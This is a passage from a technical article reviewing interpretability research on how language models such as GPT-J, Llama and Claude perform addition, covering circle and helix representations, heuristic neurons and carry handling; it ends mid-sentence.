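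The drawback is that the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two points move apart. Its distance from the centre is $|\cos((x-y)/2)|$, which is 0.95 for 37 and 48. For 37 + 42 the points are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre. It is also the centre for 38 + 43, even though the first sum ends in 9 and the second in 1. A Pizza network should therefore give the right answer a lower logit when the two numbers are nearly opposite, whereas in the Clock the difference $a-b$ has no effect.

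Zhong and colleagues tested this on sums modulo 59. When they isolated a circle in a network whose attention weights were fixed and equal, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. This network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the others. A network with ordinary, learned attention showed no such dependence on $a-b$ and got every sum right with three circles.

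This division may be less sharp than it seems. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of networks trained on the same task, along with the two that Zhong and colleagues published. In both Clock and Pizza networks, the values entering the first MLP layer formed a filled disc, which results from adding two points on a circle, rather than the ring that results from adding angles. The researchers conclude that the pure Clock representation does not occur naturally. However, this result concerns only the input to the first MLP layer. In deeper networks, later layers often did form a circle for the sum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders.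 Each circle narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and together the circles leave only one.

These disputes are about small networks that do only modular addition, but they matter for language models too. Both algorithms start with the operands represented on circles and end with the angle of the sum, so finding that angle inside a model is not enough to show that the model used the Clock.

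### What the circles cannot tell apart

Angles wrap around after 360 degrees but ordinary sums do not, so rotation alone can't distinguish answers that differ by 100. In 64 + 58, the period-10 angles are 144 and 288 degrees. They add up to 432 degrees, which is the same angle as 72 degrees and gives the digit 2. The period-100 angles are 230.4 and 208.8 degrees. They add up to 439.2 degrees, which is the same angle as 79.2 degrees and gives the position of 22, but the correct answer is 122. All four periods divide 100, so 22 and 122 are at the same point on every circle. The possible answers run from 0 to 198, and for every one except 99 there is another exactly 100 away, so this ambiguity affects 9,900 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

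The helix's linear part has to distinguish 122 from 22 when the model adds 64 and 58. Positions on the line add without wrapping, so the sum lands at 122, a hundred steps away from 22. The line can be imprecise, since the model would confuse the two answers only if its position were off by more than 50. Other features could also distinguish them, such as a wave of period 200 or a marker for three-digit numbers. GPT-J might have such a marker, since its vectors change abruptly at 100.

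Llama 3.1-8B sometimes shows this ambiguity. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied the internal result of such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the probability of the answer 14 rose, but so did that of 114, which occasionally became more likely than 14. They suggest that sums of months are so small that the model never needs to represent their hundreds digit.

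### Why not add along the line alone?

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a line could add numbers accurately without the circles. They fitted a line to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 after the first layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on it. They counted a sum as right if the result was closest to the position of the correct answer. For answers below 100, fewer than 20% of the sums were right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J.

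A line with an $R^2$ of 0.997 is still too imprecise for addition, because $R^2$ measures error relative to the spread of all the numbers. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so this fit has a typical error of about 1.6 for each number. Adding two numbers raises the error to about 2.2, and the result has to be within 0.5 of the correct answer. If the errors are normally distributed, this would happen about 18% of the time, which agrees with the experiment. Getting 95% of the sums right would require an $R^2$ of about 0.99996.

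Neither part of the helix needs this precision. The period-10 circle only has to separate ten positions, and the line can be off by two or three steps and still distinguish 22 from 122. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this to people adding with decimal digits instead of a slide rule. They call the experiment preliminary, and it rules out only one way of reading a line from one layer. The result is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a GPT-2-XL trained without any text lacked the short periods and was often off by exactly one.

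### The path through GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined GPT-J in most detail because its MLP layers are simpler than Llama's. They measured each component's total effect and direct effect. The total effect is how much the logit of the correct answer rises, by any route, when they copy in the component's output from another run. The direct effect counts only the route straight from the component to the logits. A component with a large total effect and a small direct effect must be passing information to later components.

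| Step | Attention heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the operands' helices to the last position | 11 heads, mostly in layers 9–14 | – |
| Build the helix of the sum | possibly 4 mixed heads in layers 15–18 | 14–18 |
| Turn the helix of the sum into logits | 5 heads, mostly in layers 24–26 | 19–27 |

Copying the outputs of just 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads achieved 83.9% of the effect of copying all of them. Eleven of the 20 attend to the two operands and copy information from them, which mostly MLP layers use. Five late heads attend to the last position, where they pick up the helix of the sum from earlier MLP layers. The other four combine both roles. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked this classification by replacing each head's output with only the helices that its type should carry, and the 20 heads kept almost 80% of their effect.

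The MLP layers matter more. Eleven of the 28 (layers 14 to 27 except 15, 24 and 25) were enough to achieve 95% of the effect of all 28. Through layer 18, a helix for $a+b$ fits their outputs increasingly well, and they affect the answer mostly indirectly. From layer 19 on, the helix fits less well and their direct effect grows. Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the whole residual stream at the last position with a helix for $a+b$. In some layers, this nine-term helix restored the answer better than 27 principal components did.

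They then looked at individual neurons, the units of an MLP layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, called its preactivation, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. They kept the 4,587 neurons with the largest estimated effect, about 1% of the total, and set all others to their average values. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts correctly. They fitted the preactivation of each of these neurons with a formula based on the helix:

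$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\;b,\;a+b\}}\left[c_t\,t + \sum_{T\,\in\,\{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t}\cos\frac{2\pi(t-d_{T,t})}{T}\right]$$

Each neuron has its own 27 constants $c$ and $d$. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real values with the fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. The fits depend mainly on $a$ and $b$ in layers 14 to 18 and mainly on $a+b$ in layers 19 to 27, which matches the division of work in the table. These results support the claim that the neurons read from helices, but they do not establish that the neurons jointly carry out one algorithm. A rival account describes the neurons as a collection of separate heuristics.

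### Mistakes of exactly ten

GPT-J's errors give some information about the last step. When it got a sum wrong, its answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Scoring answers by their position on the circles predicts such mistakes. If the four circles have equal strength and the correct answer is 85, then 85 scores 4, and 75 and 95 both score 3.81 because they have the same position as 85 on every circle except the largest. No number with a different last digit scores above 1.49.

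A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low. If forgotten carries caused these errors, the errors should be more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They therefore attribute the errors to how the model reads the answer from the helix. GPT-J's logits vary most strongly with period 10, so answers 10 above or below the correct one also get high logits. The logits also tend to fall slightly as the candidate answers grow, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common.

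### The step that nobody isolated in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark identified the layers that receive the operands' helices and the layers that produce the sum's helix, but they could not isolate the step in between, where the model would multiply cosines and sines. They hypothesize that the model uses the trigonometric identities.

GPT-J's neurons do not multiply two inputs directly, but the multiplication could be spread over many of them. Any function that curves like a square produces the product $xy$ when applied to the sum $x+y$, since $(x+y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$, and other neurons can cancel $x^2$ and $y^2$. The Pizza algorithm also starts from $x+y$, so it is hard to distinguish the two methods by a neuron's inputs. How the logits depend on $a-b$ could help to distinguish them, but the formula for the preactivations has no term for this difference.

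### A different picture in Llama

The evidence for the Clock is also weakest in Llama 3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, which got 98.0% of the sums right, compared with about 80% for GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A helix describes Llama's operands well, but replacing the last position's vector with a helix for the sum worked noticeably less well in Llama than in the other two. Kumar and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they removed the directions of the curved shapes they had fitted to quantities in addition problems. Accuracy fell by 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia and only 2.0 in Llama. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses additional algorithms because its MLP layers are gated.

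Each neuron in a gated MLP layer takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. It can therefore multiply a feature of one operand by a feature of the other in a single step. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found neurons that seem to do this. The researchers first located the layer where Llama combines the operands. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, swapping either operand at the last position had the expected effect in more than 95% of cases, up to the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, swapping an operand mostly failed, but swapping the result worked.

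They then identified the 28 neurons in this MLP layer, about 0.2% of the total, that write most strongly into the directions holding the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums with two large operands. The 28 neurons form separate groups for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the circle for that period. In the period-2 group, for example, one neuron responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and another when two even numbers make an even sum. Without these two neurons, probability shifts from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity.

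This is the closest anyone in this line of work has come to finding the missing step in a large model, but the cleanest examples come from questions about time. In about 17 of the 28 neurons for those questions, one weighted sum depends on one operand and the second weighted sum depends on the other. One of these neurons multiplies a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 by a signal that the number of added hours is 1 more than a multiple of 5. In ordinary addition, both weighted sums of every neuron depend on both operands, so the neurons do not simply multiply a cosine of $a$ by a cosine of $b$. The researchers think this may be because the operands are already partly combined by layer 18. The groups with periods 20 and 50 may explain part of the weak fit in Llama, since Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix contains neither period.

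Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models with one-digit tokens, such as Gemma-2-9B, need an extra procedure to combine the digits into a number before they can rotate the helix.

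## Is addition one algorithm or many separate rules?

The Clock adds every pair of numbers by the same procedure. A model could instead add with many narrow rules. For 37 + 48, one rule might raise the logits of all numbers between 80 and 90, and another those of all numbers that end in 5. Neither rule finds the answer alone, but 85 is the only number whose logit both rules raise. The same neuron can look like one of these rules or like part of the Clock, which makes it hard to tell which description fits the model.

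### Rough size and exact remainders

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition, then used the output matrix to calculate how much each layer's attention heads and MLP add to the logit of every number from 0 to 520. They found that different outputs play different roles. For the question "Put together 15 and 93", some raise the logits of all numbers near the answer, 108, while others raise the logits of all numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by some number, such as 2. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of even numbers, and the strongest waves in layer 40's attention output have periods 5 and 10. The five strongest waves in the final logits are enough to identify 108.

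Long waves can only give the answer's rough size. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is just 0.7% lower at 118, and the model doesn't place the peak exactly. When Zhou and colleagues kept only this wave in the layers' outputs, the model got about 96.5% of the sums wrong, with its answers spread in a bell curve around the right one. When they kept only the wave of period 2, the answer had the correct parity 99.59% of the time. Short waves make up for the long waves' imprecision, as the helix's circles do for its line. Once the short waves narrow the answer to numbers ending in 8, the long waves only have to be higher at 108 than at 98 and 118.

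Zhou and colleagues then removed one group of waves at a time. Their filter replaces a component's output with the closest vector that adds nothing to the number logits at the chosen frequencies. They put the boundary at a period of 10.4, so that period 10 and everything shorter counts as high frequency. The unfiltered model answered 99.74% of the test sums correctly. The table gives its accuracy with the filter:

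| Frequencies removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| High | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

Without low frequencies in the MLP layers, the model's wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100. It still found the last digit but had lost the size. Without high frequencies in the attention outputs, every error was smaller than 6. (One sentence in the June 2024 version of the paper swaps the roles of high and low frequencies, but its results table supports the description here.)

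The division between attention and MLP layers is not strict. Removing the high frequencies from the MLP layers alone lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and removing them from attention alone lowers it by 21, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLP layers must therefore hold remainder information that the model uses when the attention heads fail to supply it. The filter acts only on directions that the output matrix maps to waves over the numbers, so it can miss information that an early layer writes in other directions for later layers to use.

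Zhou and colleagues looked at wrong answers from other models and found that they were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J, 73% for Microsoft's Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM-2, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the last digit of a wrong answer were random, the share would be about 10%. They take the similarity between models as a sign that the closed ones also use Fourier features. This is weak evidence, because a model that stores separate digits makes the same mistakes, as Levy and Geva argued for Llama 3 8B.

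### Two paths in Claude, and the same pattern in Llama

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), summarize the finding as two separate pathways, one that estimates the size of the result and one that determines its last digit. For 37 + 48, the first would place the answer in the eighties and the second would make its last digit 5.

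The Anthropic researchers found these pathways in a cross-layer transcoder, which they trained to substitute for Claude's MLP layers. It is built from a large number of features, few of which are active at once. One feature responds to sums that end in 5. The transcoder only approximates Claude, so the pathways could partly reflect the transcoder rather than Claude.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the same features in the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. They then scored how well each neuron's contribution separates sums with a given property from the rest. The score is the probability that the neuron contributes more on a random sum with the property than on a random sum without it.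 A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 or 1 means almost perfect separation.

For each of the ten possible last digits, Arora and colleagues found a neuron with a score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The best one, for sums that end in 1, reached 0.999. Its average attribution score was only 2.4% on those sums (and 0.04% on the others), so the answer must depend on many neurons together. They also found neurons for the tens digit, but these are noisier, and they suspect that these neurons track the approximate sum instead of the digit, which would match Claude's two paths.

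As a check, they repeated the search for remainders after division by 2 to 9. They found one neuron that distinguishes odd from even sums, and one in the last layer that counts against an answer when the sum is not a multiple of 5. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

These neurons seem to be used outside arithmetic too. An automatic description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years in texts about US presidents, and marks the "201" in 2017 and the "179" in 1797. Llama's tokenizer splits a year into its first three digits and its last digit, so the neuron is active just before a 7. It probably promotes numbers ending in 7 wherever such a number fits the text.

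### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that such neurons are the whole mechanism. In their view, a model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large set of memorized rules that each push the answer a little, rather than on an algorithm or memorized answers. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four operations. They used only problems that the model solved when looking for the mechanism.

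They first located the components that matter. They used activation patching, copying one component's output at a time from a problem with answer $r'$ into a problem with answer $r$, and measured

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P_{\text{after}}(r')}{P_{\text{before}}(r')} + \frac{P_{\text{before}}(r)}{P_{\text{after}}(r)}\right) - 1$$

where the labels refer to the model's probabilities before and after the change. A component without influence gets 0, and the effect grows if the change makes the other problem's answer more likely or the right answer less likely. Few attention heads had a large effect. Six were enough for addition, subtraction or division, and 20 for multiplication, and the most general ones each copy one operand or the operator to the last position. The MLP layers from the middle of the network onwards matter more there, and a linear probe can find the answer at that position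 only from layer 16 on.

Nikankin and colleagues repeated the measurement for single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, 1.5% of the total, are enough for the model to compute its answers. They judged this by faithfulness. To calculate it, they replaced everything outside the selected parts with its average over many problems and divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit. They then rescaled the result so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged scores 0. The selected heads with complete MLP layers scored 0.96 on average. This doesn't mean 96% accuracy, because a right answer with a logit slightly below the highest still gets a ratio just below 1.

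They then mapped each neuron's activity over all pairs of operands. By looking at many maps, they arrived at five types of rule:

| Type of rule | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result has a certain remainder | first operand leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Pattern | certain digits stand in certain places | result has a 6 in the tens place |
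| Identical operands | both operands are equal | 68 − 68 |
| Several results (division only) | the result is one of two to four numbers | 4, 5 or 7 |

An automatic procedure matches neurons to rules. If $k$ problems satisfy a rule, the procedure takes the $k$ problems on which the neuron is most active, and accepts the match if at least 60% of them satisfy the rule. For rules about the result, it first multiplies the neuron's activity by the logit that the neuron's output gives to the right answer. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation follow at least one rule.

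The threshold is more lenient for some rules than for others. Half of all problems have an even first operand, so a neuron with no connection to parity would score about 50% on that rule. Few problems have a result from 150 to 180, so a score of 60% on that rule is strong evidence. A neuron can also match several rules, and many of the ranges overlap.

### What happens without the rules?

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by ablating (setting to zero) all neurons of one type, for example those that respond to an even first operand. They then compared accuracy on problems that satisfy the rule with accuracy on problems that don't. For most rules, accuracy dropped more on the matching problems. It had averaged 95% on these and fell by 29%. The researchers attribute the modest drop to the many other rules that still apply to each problem, and to neurons that don't respond to every problem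 they should cover.

In the second ablation, they took a single problem, such as "226 − 68 =", and used its operands and answer (158) to list the rules that should apply. They then removed the neurons that best match those rules. This hurt accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules do not apply. The neurons that matter for a problem can therefore be predicted from its numbers.

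The developers of Pythia-6.9B published copies of the model from different stages of training. Removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. The final set of rules built up gradually. At each stage, 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution came from neurons that would still follow the same rule at the end of training. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules replaced an earlier mechanism.

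The two older models, GPT-J and Pythia, solved only 23% and 30% of additions on these prompts. Both solved close to 80% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, which used numbers below 100 and different prompts. So the two studies tested GPT-J under rather different conditions, and the bag of heuristics describes the minority of larger sums that it got right. A model might rotate a helix where its number vectors are regular and use patchier rules elsewhere.

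Llama 3 8B solved 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the remaining errors arose because too few rules applied to a problem, or because the neurons with applicable rules pushed too weakly towards the right answer. They compared 50 solved problems with 50 failed ones. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. However, those neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly lower, which fits the second.

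This is thin evidence for an account of errors. The difference is small, and failing a problem partly means giving the right answer a low logit. The bag-of-rules account also doesn't predict which wrong answer the model will give. If the model scores answers on circles, we should expect misses of exactly 10, which are common in GPT-J. A bag of rules would also produce these misses if its rules for the last digit were more reliable than its rules for ranges, but the account doesn't imply that they are.

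### One group of neurons for each decimal place

Baeumel and colleagues propose a more orderly account of these neurons, in which Llama 3 splits 347 + 231 into the one-digit sums 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2 and computes them in parallel with three groups of MLP neurons. School addition is similar in that it uses the same table of one-digit sums for every column.

One study looked for neurons that respond to the sum of the digits in a single position. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all contain 7 + 1 in the units. A neuron belongs to the units group if its activity is similar across such problems and different for other pairs of units digits. The Fisher score measures this by comparing the variation between groups of problems with the variation within them. All problems had three-digit operands and results, and none involved a carry.

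To test the groups, Baeumel and colleagues swapped their activity between problems. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but gave the units group the activity it has for 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units, the answer should become 573. The table shows how often the model's answer to an addition changed to exactly the intended number, among 200 pairs of problems:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
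|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These figures are favourable because Baeumel and colleagues chose the Fisher threshold that worked best for each group. Even so, the figures are far higher than the 10% to 15% that Levy and Geva reached when they reversed a digit's direction in a copying task. The swaps also have side effects. In Llama 3 8B, the units swap lowered the original answer's probability by 79 percentage points and raised the intended answer's by 31. Other mixtures of the two answers' digits gained 18 points, and answers that were not mixtures gained the remaining 30. In OLMo 2 7B, the same swap raised the probability of answers with a changed hundreds digit by about 22 points, and half of that increase went to answers where only the hundreds digit had changed.

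The groups are also large. On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of them, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Swapping so many neurons moves a lot of information at once, so it is less surprising that the swaps worked but more surprising that they were selective.

A sharper test is whether the units group also passes on the carry. The sum 347 + 415 = 762 has a carry from the units, and 347 + 231 = 578 does not. If the units group passes on the carry, giving it the activity from the first problem while the model solves the second should turn 578 into 582. If it holds only the digit, the result should be 572. Answers like 572 gained clearly more probability than answers like 582, and Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model determines carries elsewhere.

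The same result counts against a simple version of the two paths, in which the model outputs the number closest to its rough estimate that has the right last digit. If the estimate stayed at 578 and the last digit changed to 2, the model would output 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. If the digits are evenly distributed, the closest candidate lies in the next ten in about 42% of such swaps and in the same ten in another 42%, with the rest tied, so the two kinds of answer should have gained about equally. The simple version could still hold if the units group, being so large, also carries part of the rough estimate.

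Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics are parts of these groups. In a small sample of neurons, they found one in the units group that responds to even results and one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999. A rule about remainders would then belong to the units group, and a rule about ranges to a group for a higher digit. But a neuron that responds to the range from 150 to 180, the example that Nikankin and colleagues use, and not to 250 to 280 needs both the hundreds and the tens digits.

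### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Almost all of this evidence comes from bare equations. If a model had learned rules for that format alone, it might use different neurons for a word problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as equations, as word problems and as Python code, always with the answer as a single token at the end. They ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, separately for each format.

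The three rankings overlap most when one keeps the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer, and the overlap shrinks as the lists grow longer. Naganna and colleagues interpret this as a small core of neurons that all three formats share, plus others specific to one format. When they classified the shared neurons using the procedure of Nikankin and colleagues, each neuron consistently fell under the same kind of rule in all three formats.

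A model sometimes solves a calculation in one format and fails in another. To find out why, they copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one, at the last position only. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. So the later layers can produce the answer in either format once these neurons have the right activity, and the failure must arise earlier, perhaps when the model extracts the two numbers from the text.

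The transfer doesn't show how the neurons compute the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a probe can read the answer at the last position starting around the first layer with copied neurons. Copying the activations of 3,200 or fewer well-chosen neurons from a successful run is therefore close to copying the result, whatever procedure produced it.

### A rule or a reader of the helix?

Suppose a neuron's input follows a wave of period 10 in the sum $s$, and the neuron is silent until the wave exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

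$$\text{activity} = \max\left(0,\ \cos\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10} - \theta\right)$$

| Last digit of the sum | Wave | Activity with θ = 0.5 | Activity with θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| any other | negative | 0 | 0 |

With the higher threshold, the neuron responds only to sums that end in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a pattern rule, Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a neuron that reads the period-10 circle, and both would be right. One of the addition neurons that Nikankin and colleagues list has the same ambiguity. The ten numbers it promotes most, which include 164, 464, 63, 363 and 963, all end in 63 or 64. Their procedure classifies it under patterns with a 6 in the tens place, but a neuron that reads a period-100 circle would behave the same way.

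Several of the experiments above don't distinguish between the descriptions. Zhou and colleagues' filters separate long waves from short ones, but a bag of rules would respond to the filters in much the same way. A rule that promotes the numbers from 150 to 180 produces a single bump in the logits, and about 90% of the variation in such a bump lies in waves with periods longer than 31. A rule about the last digit produces only waves of period 10 or less. The ablations by rule don't settle the question either, because if neurons read circles, the ones tuned to a final 8 or to an even sum will also be the ones that matter for an answer of 158.

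A model that adds by rotation also makes errors if its angles are noisy, so Llama's errors, which Nikankin and colleagues contrast with the reliability of a true algorithm, are not evidence that it uses separate rules. The helix formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the inputs of GPT-J's neurons shows that the neurons take waves as input, but each neuron could still act as a separate rule.

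Some neurons do fit better with the idea that models learned a mixed collection of whatever rules were useful in the training text. Nikankin and colleagues list a subtraction neuron for results divisible by 8. The ten numbers it promotes most, among them 192, 384, 576 and 768, are all multiples of 16, and no combination of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 picks these out. In Llama's first MLP layer, which prepares the operands, one neuron responds to numbers near 17 and near 170, which are far apart on a helix but begin with the same digits.

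The search by Arora and colleagues gives evidence for both sides. They found no rules based on remainders after division by 3 or 7, which a collection of arbitrary rules for addition could include. This fits circles whose periods divide 10, but it also fits decimal digits. On the other side, the neurons cover the last digits unevenly. By a looser criterion, a score of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, Arora and colleagues list eleven neurons for sums that end in 6 and only two each for sums that end in 4 or 8. A rotation treats all ten positions on the circle alike, so one would expect a more even spread, though the counts are small and individual neurons differ a lot in strength.

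The best evidence for circles comes from 28 neurons that *Arithmetic in the Wild* identified in Llama 3.1 8B. Each neuron looks like a separate rule, but their combined outputs indicate the sum's position on several circles. There would be no reason to expect this if the rules were unrelated. Here the rules seem to be parts of a single algorithm, at least in one layer of one model.

A more direct test would change the sum's position on the circle and follow the effect through the later layers. If these layers use the angle on the circle, rotating the period-10 part of the vector by 36 degrees should raise the last digit by 1, whatever the sum. If they apply separate rules, the rotation should succeed more often when the new last digit is one that many neurons cover, such as 6, than when it is 4 or 8.

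## What happens when numbers span several tokens and digits must be carried?

On paper, we find the first digit of a sum last. In 246 + 155 = 401, the units add up to 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. The tens add up to 9, which the carry raises to 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. Then we add 2 + 1 + 1 and write 4. A model that writes one digit per token from left to right has to write the 4 first. If the second number were 152, the answer would be 398, so the last digit of an input can change the first digit of the output.

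The difficulty comes from columns whose digits sum to 9. Such a column passes on whatever carry it receives (*The Confidence Shortcut*, 2026), whereas a sum of 10 or more always sends a carry to the left and a sum of 8 or less never does. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9, so the column immediately to the right is enough to determine the carry in about 90% of random sums, and the two columns to the right are enough in at least 99%.

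Writing the answer backwards removes the problem. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes reversed addition, in which the inputs and the answer all start with the units, so each carry goes to the digit written next. The model can then work out the carry from the column it has just finished. For example, if the tens digits sum to 9, a 0 written below them means there is a carry into the hundreds, and a 9 means there is none. Ordinary text lacks this advantage because it puts the leading digit first.

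### How far ahead do models look?

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look one column ahead. In their heuristic, a model about to write the hundreds digit adds up the tens digits and takes the carry from that sum. If two carries are possible, it picks one at random. For 246 + 155, it would write 3 or 4 with equal probability.

They tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, with 100 problems for each of five carry situations. The table shows how often the first digit was right:

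| Situation | Example | Does the tens column settle the carry? | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | yes | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the units reaches the hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | no | 77% | 81% |
| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | yes | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | no | 71% | 86% |

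The errors occur where the heuristic predicts them, but there are fewer than it predicts. Random choice would give 50% accuracy in the third and fifth rows, and both models did much better, so they must use some information about the units.

The overall accuracy supports the same conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the heuristic gets 97.4% of first digits right, close to the 94.6% they measured for Mistral and the 97.1% for Gemma. But their calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. With random digits the heuristic gets only about 95%, and even the best possible guess that ignores the units gets about 96%, below Gemma's 97.1%.

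They also trained linear probes on the vector from which the model writes the first digit. The probes identified the answer's tens digit much more accurately than its units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time at every layer (chance is 10%). This is weaker evidence of a short lookahead than it seems, because to get the carry right a model only needs to know whether the units sum to 10 or more, not the answer's units digit.

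Llama 3 8B scored 99% to 100% in all five situations, but it writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it never has to produce the first digit before the others. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested it on six-digit numbers, which it reads and writes as two tokens each. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it must write 223 before 016, and the 3 in 223 depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, where the digits sum to 9. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in such problems, but not when the carry started in the neighboring hundreds column.

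### Adding more than two numbers

With more numbers, carries can be larger than 1, and more column sums become ambiguous. When four numbers are added, the carry into a column can be as large as 3, so a tens sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 does not settle the carry into the hundreds. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens sum to 28, and the next carry is 2 or 3 depending on the units. For random digits and up to ten numbers $k$, the heuristic gets the first digit right with probability

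$$1 - \frac{k-1}{20}$$

The table compares this with the share of complete answers the models got right without an example in the prompt:

| Numbers added | Heuristic, first digit | Mistral-7B, whole answer | Gemma-7B, whole answer | Llama 3 8B, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 90% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41.7% | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| 6 | 75% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 11.0% |

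When the prompt included one worked example, the heuristic predicted Mistral's and Gemma's accuracy on the first digit well, but it does not explain why accuracy on whole answers collapses. In a four-digit answer, the heuristic can get only the first two digits wrong, since the tens digit depends on a carry from the units column right next to it. It would therefore get roughly 70% of answers right when adding four numbers, far more than any of the models did. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that models do worse than the heuristic when adding many numbers, and suspect that such sums are rare in training text.

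### The carry as a noisy quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain carry errors without a fixed lookahead. They suppose that the model estimates how close the columns to the right come to producing a carry. The exact value of this carry potential is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the digit sum of the next column, $r_2$ that of the column after it, and so on. The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 246 + 155, $\Phi$ is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, so the carry is 1. For 246 + 152 it is 0.98, so the carry is 0. If the model's estimate has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, it will often confuse these two cases. With $\delta$ as the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

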